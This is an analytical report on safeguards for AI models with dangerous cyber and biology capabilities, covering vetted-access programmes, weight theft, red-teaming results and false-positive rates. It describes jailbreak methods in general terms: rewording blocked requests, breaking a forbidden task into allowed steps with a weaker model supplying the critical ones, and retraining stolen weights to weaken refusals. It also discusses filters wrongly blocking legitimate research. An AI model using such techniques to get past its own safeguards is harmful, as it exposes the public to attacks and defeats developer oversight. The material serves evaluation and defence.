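Verification probably gives less assurance in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a client's written permission for a particular test. A virologist's credentials show competence and employment, but Anthropic's broad biology restrictions are meant to guard against well-resourced teams, whose members may have both. Checking the intended project and the laboratory helps, but it can't rule out a second project that the applicant doesn't mention.

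### OpenAI's trusted access for cyber

OpenAI admitted far more people at an earlier stage. CyberScoop reported that on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced an expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and organisations. Applicants go through know-your-customer checks, like the identity checks banks carry out. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the expansion with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview.

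The programme has several tiers, and users who pass stricter verification get more powerful capabilities. When the programme expanded in April, the highest tier gave users access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Approval can also change how a general model responds, as it does with GPT-5.5.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to handle a similar danger. Anthropic thought its model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely, while OpenAI said it wanted its tools to be as widely available as possible without enabling misuse. By October their approaches were more alike. Anthropic now also offers tiers of access and accepts individuals in the lowest one, but it still limits exploit development to organisations.

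### Objections to selective access

One complaint is that these programmes favour large companies and insiders. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors could not use the model. Glasswing members also benefited from the October change. Anthropic said that existing members would move to Specialized Access, whereas new applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to test systemically important infrastructure and explain why Red Team Access is not enough.

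Anthropic's main defence is that attackers often target the partners' software, so repairs to it protect people who never use Claude. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In May it changed its rules to let partners share findings with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to Creative Collaboration's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* (2026). This change largely addresses the worry that partners would keep their discoveries to themselves, but it does less for a small company whose product no partner has reason to examine.

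Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. They can get Defense Access, which covers bug bounty work (finding flaws for rewards). If they registered a new one-person firm without a recognised credential, they would still have to wait a year and find a second certified tester. On average, organisations do have more to lose and leave more evidence to check, and Anthropic can defend the rule on those grounds. But some independent researchers have long public records of reporting flaws responsibly, which are better evidence of good conduct than a business registration.

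Foreign organisations had more access in the spring than in September. After the June expansion, Glasswing had partners in over 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). Mythos 5.1 came out in September, after the government's June export controls had ended, but only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The October guide to the cyber programme lists no nationality requirement, but the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier. A European power company that wants this access must therefore go through a review involving a foreign government.

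Cost is a separate barrier that is easier to lower. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). A discounted subscription is useful to a virologist, but it does not remove the filters.

Developers have a reason to limit how many organisations they approve, since each one adds to the risk that an attacker will take over an account. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of this per year, the chance that it happens to at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Strict login rules can make wider access safer by lowering the risk for each organisation. They are also easier to justify than a preference for well-known companies.

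The developer still decides who gets access, and it has commercial relationships with many of the applicants. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be the best host for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals. At present, a rejected applicant to the Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

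### When someone steals the weights

All of these programmes assume that people reach the model through the developer's servers. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic conceded that a highly capable, well-resourced state might well get at the model's biological abilities without the filters if it tried hard enough, for example by stealing the weights.

A thief who copies the model's weights to another data centre can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and probes, which are separate from the weights. Identity checks, usage logs and account suspensions don't apply either, because the thief has no account. The model's trained refusals are stored in the weights, but a capable thief can weaken those refusals with further training.

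Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so someone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one. Anthropic can close a hijacked account and limit the damage to what the attacker has already obtained, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security controls for the release and said that its protections against this threat were still under development. It did not believe that such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk of access was higher than for other models on the market. The comparison with other models offers limited reassurance, because it covers the chance of access and not the harm that could follow, and the card describes Mythos 5 as Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons as low but significantly uncertain, and higher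 than for any of its previous models.

Request filters remain useful against the great majority of attackers, who cannot break into a leading AI company. But making the filters more accurate adds no protection against a state that has stolen the model's weights. A developer worried mainly about states should therefore spend more on protecting the weights, even if that doesn't benefit the users and critics who see only the filters.

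### Removing the capability instead

Developers who publish their model's weights cannot limit who uses the unrestricted model, because anyone can download it and run it without a filter. They can instead try to keep the model from gaining a dangerous capability by removing relevant material from its training data. OpenAI did this with erotic text for GPT-4.

Removing cyberattack material from a model's training data may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a developer's last model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its next one would score 90% with ordinary training data. The developer removes the cyberattack material, and the new model scores 80%, which is still 50 points higher than the last model.

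In this example, the removal doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the new model still scores 50 points higher than its predecessor, so five-sixths of the improvement remains. Something like this could easily happen, because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which developers have strong reasons to keep improving. A model that understands how software works can often figure out how to break it even if it has read few descriptions of attacks.

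A test score also doesn't measure how much harder the removal would make real attacks. The missing material might matter more on difficult targets than on the test tasks, or an attacker might supply it by giving the model a few documents to read. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the kind of material the developer removed. How long the reduction lasts depends on how much data and computing power this training would take, which the score doesn't measure.

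Removing hazardous knowledge from a model may work better for biology than for cybersecurity, because knowledge of particular pathogens and laboratory methods may be easier to separate from general ability than knowledge of how to attack software. Removing it could also hinder useful medical research.

When a developer removes skills from a model, attackers and defenders both lose them. A hospital's security team that downloads the model gets the same weakened version as a criminal. To restore the missing skills for the hospital, the developer would have to train another version and control who receives it.

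## Testing whether the restrictions hold

Vetting users achieves little if unvetted users can get past the filters with some effort. Developers therefore have people and programs attack the restrictions before and after release, a practice called red-teaming.

An ordinary refusal test can't replace testing by attackers who keep rewording a request until it works. Anthropic gave its new models harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of them with its classifiers on, and Mythos 5 to 97.09% without those classifiers. The gap is within the margin of error, so the classifiers seem to make no difference on this test, probably because they cover only a few technical fields. The test also included no attackers who reworded their requests.

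### What a fair test needs

When a model fails to complete a harmful task, its restrictions may have stopped it, or the task may have been too hard. To tell these causes apart, Anthropic designed cyber tasks that weaker models, at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed, the likely reason was a refusal or a block. The tasks included exploiting flaws, developing ransomware and taking over a target system, and they required anywhere from a few actions to a long series. The drawback is that tasks an older model can do are less dangerous than the work that made the new model worrying.

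A test also needs attackers with enough skill and time. For example, volunteers working for an afternoon could not test Anthropic's expectation that its classifiers, though imperfect, would withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

Testers' access matters as much as their skill. A real attacker can automate requests through the API and start again after being blocked, so testers who can't do the same give the restrictions an easier test. Testers should also attack the system that the public will use, with every layer of protection switched on. Testing each layer separately also helps to show where a weakness lies.

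Finally, the testers have to count their attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and repeat themselves, so the number of attempts is most useful when reported with the hours spent and the attackers' experience. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra passes for a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

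The result also depends on what counts as a success. Getting one harmful answer is the easiest. A task-specific jailbreak gets past the restrictions on one task, while a universal jailbreak gets past them on most or all tasks in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, because someone who has one can do harm on a large scale without finding a new jailbreak each time.

### The attacks on Fable 5's cyber filters

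Anthropic ran several kinds of tests before the June launch, some of which did not use Fable 5 itself. To let more people take part, it put very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and had participants attack that model.

| Test | System under test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Fable 5 | 410 runs | Filters flagged 407, after 27 turns on average |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
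| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers within hours, later some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on another method | Exploited one Firefox flaw, but found no universal jailbreak |

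The ExploitBench figure measures detection, not resistance to attack. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model attempted each flaw five times under each of two sets of conditions, for a total of 410 runs. Nobody tried to disguise the exploit work. The result is good evidence that the filter eventually recognises undisguised exploit development, but it does not show what happens when someone tries to hide the purpose.

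The bounties did test that. Anthropic ran them with the security company Gray Swan, paying participants for jailbreaks that got the model to complete a set task. Participants could write their own system prompt and use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work. By 5 June, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated to roughly 1,000 hours of work. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick variations on one another. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, which is a serious effort but much smaller than the number of attempts makes it seem. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and both needed task-specific adjustments.

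The private competition gave verified participants access to Fable 5 itself. If its 2,000 submissions had been independent attempts of equal quality, having no successes would suggest a true success rate below about 0.15%. That estimate is of little use for judging the best attacker, who may be far better than the average participant. Anthropic also noted that participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. It added that the competition was short and that identity checks limited the number of participants. Anthropic has since continued the competition as paid hourly work because the challenge was so difficult and the company wanted to keep participants engaged.

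The automated attacker had fewer of these handicaps. Anthropic built it from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training and let it go back or start over after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker was the same each time, these results are the clearest evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than those on earlier models.

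The 5% result is weaker evidence about the remaining risk. Anthropic told SC Media, a security trade publication, that the tasks were mostly simple and did not represent real cyber use, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. That makes the 5% less alarming. But Anthropic also developed this attacker as part of its work to improve the classifiers, and it trained them on attacks from its automated systems, so Fable 5's classifiers may have been unusually well prepared for this attacker.

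### Why AISI got in when the bounty hunters did not

AISI's testers needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity, including how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to finish a long one, though they were still modifying the attack when the model launched.

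The main difference is what counted as success. A bounty participant had to complete a whole task, so a single harmful answer earned nothing, while AISI reported single harmful answers as findings. AISI's testers were also specialists, and they attacked the final launch safeguards, whereas most bounty attempts targeted a closely related version.

A filter has more chances to block a long task than a single question. For example, if an attacker gets each step past the filter 90% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task gets through without a block only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Real steps are not independent, and an attacker who finds a reliable method may keep using it. Still, this helps explain how a filter can fail within hours on single questions and hold for days on whole operations.

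The novelty of the jailbreaks also made a difference. Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. AISI's testers developed their own jailbreaks. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to complete any of the tasks Anthropic gave them. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task using established methods. ALICE did find inconsistent blocking of borderline requests.

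Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. The evidence reasonably supports this for complete tasks, but the conclusion overstates the difficulty of getting a single answer past the safeguards, which a skilled team did on the first day. Even one answer can be valuable if it contains a working exploit.

AISI warned against using its timings to rank models. The results were interim and came from a compressed period, and its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks. AISI had earlier found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Fable 5 appeared to do better, but part of the difference could come from the time available.

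A system card published on launch day can only cover testing done by then. One remedy is to test continuously instead of once for each launch. OpenAI said in 2025 that AISI was testing the company's biology safeguards this way.

Users also test the restrictions, and their claims need checking. Days after Fable 5 came out, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and disputed the claim, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anyone who publishes a jailbreak of a model that can fall back to another should record which model gave the answer.

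### The export-control episode

The most consequential test of Fable 5's safeguards came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. Anthropic had not commissioned it. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers described bypassing the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon would not discuss the details, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

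Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same day that export controls would apply. The White House letter barring foreign nationals arrived at about 5:30 p.m. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

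Anthropic based its defence on a comparison with weaker models. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it reported that several of these models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed after reading the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She is a more credible source than Anthropic on this point, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

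Officials put more weight on the underlying model's strength and Anthropic's reaction. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. His account appears in The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, which also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and the evidence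 behind the suspicion is unclear.

Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic showed that the answers Amazon obtained were available elsewhere. The government was worried about what else someone might obtain from a much stronger model once a way past its filter was known. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models on Amazon's examples can't show whether that concern was justified. Someone would have to try the same bypass on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, and Anthropic's published account describes no such test.

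However, the order was a poor fit for the problem. It also covered Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were using with some filters deliberately lifted, so a hole in Fable 5's filter made little difference to them. The order also restricted access by nationality, so as written it would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass while stopping a Canadian hospital from checking its software.

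On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, with the new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to the safeguards of future frontier models, so they can test both the filters and the model before a broad release.

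The classifier's success rate of more than 99% against that technique gives little information about how well it would stop other attacks, because a classifier trained on a particular attack should be good at stopping that attack. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did a broader check, testing both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government acted against them.

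### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute escalated partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software engineers have long rated security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

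The case in the last column is invented. The filter blocks a user's question, so the user rewords it less plainly, and Fable 5 then points out an outdated encryption setting on the user's own test website. Any free scanner would report the same setting. The new wording works the first time, but only for this one weakness, and the user has posted it on a public forum.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Score in the invented case |
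|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, because free scanners find the same thing |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Zero, because it works on a single weakness |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI does it take to use? | High, because it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Full marks, because it is already public |

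The result is CJS-0. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so in practice the assessor would not score the other three axes. Without this rule, the invented case would score a fair number of points for being easy and well known, even though it gives an attacker no added capability. If the same wording also led the model to serious flaws that no other tool could find, the first two scores would rise and the sum of all four would determine the result.

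Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix will be available soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme it has opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

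On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. This points to a weakness in the draft, which bases the score on outputs already obtained. A researcher who tries a technique only on easy flaws will get only easy results. A zero would mean more if the assessor first had to try the technique on harder tasks.

The scale also doesn't specify who does the scoring. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass gave away, and parties who disagree about that will score the first axis differently. The scale would at least show them where they differ. To resolve the difference, they would need a tester they both accept, and CAISI is an obvious candidate.

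### Results for newer models

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same as in the draft scale, the statement covers only the top level and does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks. The underlying model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. When a model refuses less reliably, the restrictions depend more on the other layers.

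Comparable public results for Fable 5.2 and for Google's newest models are hard to find. Google submits its safety cases to an internal governance body, whose approval does not show outsiders how many attacks the safeguards withstood.

OpenAI has published more, mostly about its models' trained refusals. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share that got through by about four-fifths. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts. For the fixed set of jailbreaks described in the system card, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the older models to do badly.

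OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This reduces the risk of another common flaw, that Astra had simply learned to recognise its attacker's style. The attackers in the longer, adaptive tests were also new to Astra, which again did better than its predecessors. Anthropic's 5% figure would be more convincing with a similar control.

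That 5% isn't comparable with Astra's 8.5% because Anthropic counted completed tasks with the filters on, while OpenAI counted individual requests and measured the model's own refusals.

A successful jailbreak is also more dangerous than it was. In June, no model AISI had tested could complete its simulated attack on a small company network with basic defences. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved a harder simulation, a company network whose designers had not planted a way in. A filter with the same failure rate as one from June therefore now lets through something more dangerous. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers capability with the cyber safeguards off, so it is not evidence about whether those safeguards work.

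In biology, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model with different layers of safeguards switched off, including one with no biological safeguards. This allowed SecureBio to find that the trained refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra were weak, which testing only the finished product would have missed. The timing also helped, because SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its preliminary findings four days later, and received updated configurations from OpenAI on 6 November, eleven days before the public release.

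## Finding and reducing wrongly blocked requests

Attack tests are meant to find harmful requests that get past a filter. But on a public service, a filter blocks legitimate requests much more often than it lets harmful ones through, because almost all users have a legitimate purpose.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a developer's filter screens a million conversations, each from a different person. Ten are harmful, and the filter catches nine of them. It also blocks 0.38% of the legitimate conversations, which matches the rise in refusals Anthropic measured for its classifiers in 2025. The other numbers are invented. In this example, the filter blocks about 3,800 legitimate users to stop nine harmful ones.

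The share of flags that are correct is:

*rc* / (*rc* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful conversations that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate conversations that it blocks. In this example, 0.24% of flags are correct, or about one in 423. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same filter would flag 900 harmful ones and about four harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct.

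Moving the filter's cut-off trades one kind of mistake for the other. The loose and strict settings below are also invented.

| Cut-off | Harmful conversations caught | Legitimate conversations blocked | Legitimate blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 of 10 | 500 (0.05%) | 71 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 3,800 (0.38%) | 422 |
| Strict | 10 of 10 | 20,000 (2%) | 2,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches one more harmful conversation and blocks another 16,200 legitimate ones. The change is worth making only if a missed harmful conversation does, on average, more than 16,200 times as much damage as a wrong block. That is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not for help with defacing a website.

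### What the published rates count

In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign test prompts sent through the API. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the filters trigger in under 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because the first counts refusals of benign test prompts, while the second counts sessions in which a filter triggers.

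One figure counts single prompts, and the other counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a filter flags 0.25% of requests at random, a session of 20 requests has about a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The session figure also includes correct blocks.

Anthropic drew its test prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, which it did not list, and chose requests that were sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer. Such a set would probably not include "What is protein?", which the biology filter flagged at launch, because the question is not sensitive. Such a test can therefore miss most of the mistakes made by a filter that blocks a whole subject.

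It is also unclear whether the filters were running during the tests. Anthropic wrote in June that it had tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it reported the same API figure for Fable 5, 0.01%, but wrote that the tests in the equivalent section ran without the extra production safeguards. The 0.01% is not the filters' false-positive rate in either case, because the tests didn't measure the filters if they were off, and if they were on, a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered instead would probably have counted as answered.

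An overall rate of 4% could also mean that a filter interrupts every session about biology and no others.

How a developer defines a false positive can also change the figure. In the September card, Anthropic defines one as the blocking of a use that the classifier is not intended to block. If a toxicologist's legitimate research falls in a restricted category, blocking it does not count as a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it. A developer could therefore lower its reported error rate by restricting more kinds of work. Users need to see both the mistakes and the number of legitimate requests that the developer blocks on purpose.

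### The launch complaints and the narrower biology filter

Rob T. Lee's complaint about rerouted security work was one of several at launch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the older model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

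Biologists had been almost entirely shut out at launch, but the August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It also gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. According to an Anthropic help page, the update reached the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the services sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to get it later. For a while, the same biology question could get different treatment depending on where a customer had bought access. The page also lists drug design among the dual-use subjects in which Fable still blocks a large fraction of requests.

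The 85% figure measures the drop in all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. If the original filter produced 10,000 fallbacks, the new one would produce 1,500. Those 1,500 might all be requests that Anthropic wants to block, or many might still be errors. The 8,500 requests that no longer fall back might also include a few harmful ones.

### The cyber revision

The cyber filter became stricter in July, then improved with Fable 5.1 in September. Digital Pakistan, a news site, reported 60% fewer cyber false positives per session than before, with exploit generation and penetration testing still restricted. "Before" could mean the launch filter or the stricter July one. In the system card, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch and adds that the new filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

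Two changes contributed to the drop. Anthropic began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and it retrained the classifier to recognise defensive work such as incident response and repairing known flaws. The first change allows some work that the old rule deliberately blocked, so it needs its own safety argument. The 60% figure does not show how much each change contributed.

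Anthropic measured the improvement on real traffic. For defensive coding, it sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the filters for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer. For vulnerability finding, it sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, graded it with a language model, and separated work on source code from work on compiled binaries.

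Real sessions are much better than invented prompts for finding wrongly blocked requests, because they contain the odd phrasing and long histories that cause filters to make errors. But if the grader wrongly labels an ambiguous session as defensive, a correct block will count as a mistake. The vulnerability sample also starts from what the probes flagged, so it may leave out unusual requests.

### Whether more harmful requests got through

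There is little public evidence on biology. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether blocking fewer legitimate requests also meant catching fewer harmful ones.

The cyber evidence is better. Anthropic ran the Fable 5.1 filters on a set of harmful examples covering its prohibited and high-risk categories, and they got the maximum score. This rules out a large loss of coverage but not a small one. As a rule of thumb, if a filter misses none of *n* independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 examples. The separate test on compiled binaries can at least expose a weak filter, since Sonnet 5's filter missed some of the forbidden requests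 in it.

Attack tests add to this. Anthropic reran its automated attacker on an updated set of tasks and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5. Outside testers also tried the new filters:

- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.
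- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests, but could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

The Trajectory Labs results also show how a looser filter can help with forbidden tasks. In ten sessions, the testers broke a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, in which case the looser filter would give attackers little extra help. A useful test would give the weaker model alone the same tasks and the same amount of human effort.

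The main model became more permissive at the same time. Without a system prompt or the extra filters, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test prompts, which was almost no improvement on Fable 5's 0.01%, and its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests fell from Fable 5's 96.94% to 94.67%. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful were about illegal drugs and discouraged their use. With the claude.ai system prompt, the two models' harmless response rates were practically the same.

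### Comparing both kinds of error across models

Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* shows why a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts is not enough. Nine of the models in this biology test refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates on benign research prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20, which a biologist would find usable, to 91% for Kimi K2.6, which a biologist would find nearly useless.

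Applied Scientific ranks models by Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on prompts that a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refused 95% of dangerous prompts would have a *J* of 0.92 if it also refused 3% of benign prompts, but 0.04 if it refused 91% of them. *J* is useful for identifying a model that refuses everything, but it is a poor way to choose a cut-off for live traffic because it doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are. In the million-conversation example, *J* rises from about 0.90 at the middle setting to 0.98 at the strict one, even though the strict setting blocks another 16,200 legitimate conversations to catch one more harmful one.

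Older tests of excessive caution have become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, which pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. Models used to refuse harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The lab now marks the test as saturated, so a good score is weak evidence that a modern filter rarely blocks harmless requests.

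The newest comparison is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the index on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. Models receive harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals.

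When refusal and answer rates are combined into one score, the weights can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 93% and answers 98%. If the refusal rate counts twice as much as the answer rate, A scores 89.3 and B scores 94.7. If it counts nine times as much, A scores 96.1 and B scores 93.5. Someone choosing a model should therefore look at the two rates separately.

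Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. This makes it easier to agree on the correct response, but it excludes most of the work that the dispute over Fable 5 concerns, such as penetration testing and virology. A model could therefore score well on the index and still block a large share of legitimate research.

The company also distinguishes blocks by a provider's API from refusals by the model. It tests closed models through their developers' APIs, where either can happen, and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, as a motivated attacker could. Only the closed models' scores therefore include the effects of the provider's filters. Telling blocks from refusals also helps a developer decide whether to fix the filter or the model.

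### A procedure for finding and fixing wrong blocks

The developer first needs records that let someone reconstruct each block:

- the product, the filter version and the rules in force;
- the category, the score at each stage and the cut-off;
- the text that triggered the flag;
- what the user received, including the name of any fallback model;
- what the user did next, such as rewording the request, appealing or leaving.

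A filter may block a request because of text the user didn't write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the filters on Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. A programmer could ask an innocent question and be blocked because the model also read an old security report in the same folder. It would be impossible to explain that block from a record of the question alone.

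Next, a specialist in each restricted field should review a random sample of that field's blocked requests without seeing the filter's score, which could sway the verdict. If 240 of 400 sampled biology blocks are wrong, the share among all biology blocks is probably between 55% and 65%. To get the false-positive rate for biologists, the developer also has to estimate how many legitimate biology requests the filter allowed. A language model can grade many more cases than people can, and using one exposes fewer private conversations to staff, but people should check a sample of its verdicts.

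Reading a random sample of conversations works well for finding wrongly blocked requests because there are so many of them, but it is nearly useless for finding harmful conversations the filter missed. At the middle setting in the earlier example, the filter misses one harmful conversation in a million, so someone who reads 10,000 unflagged conversations has about a 1% chance of finding one. To find these misses, the developer needs to test the filter on known harmful examples and pay people to try to get past it.

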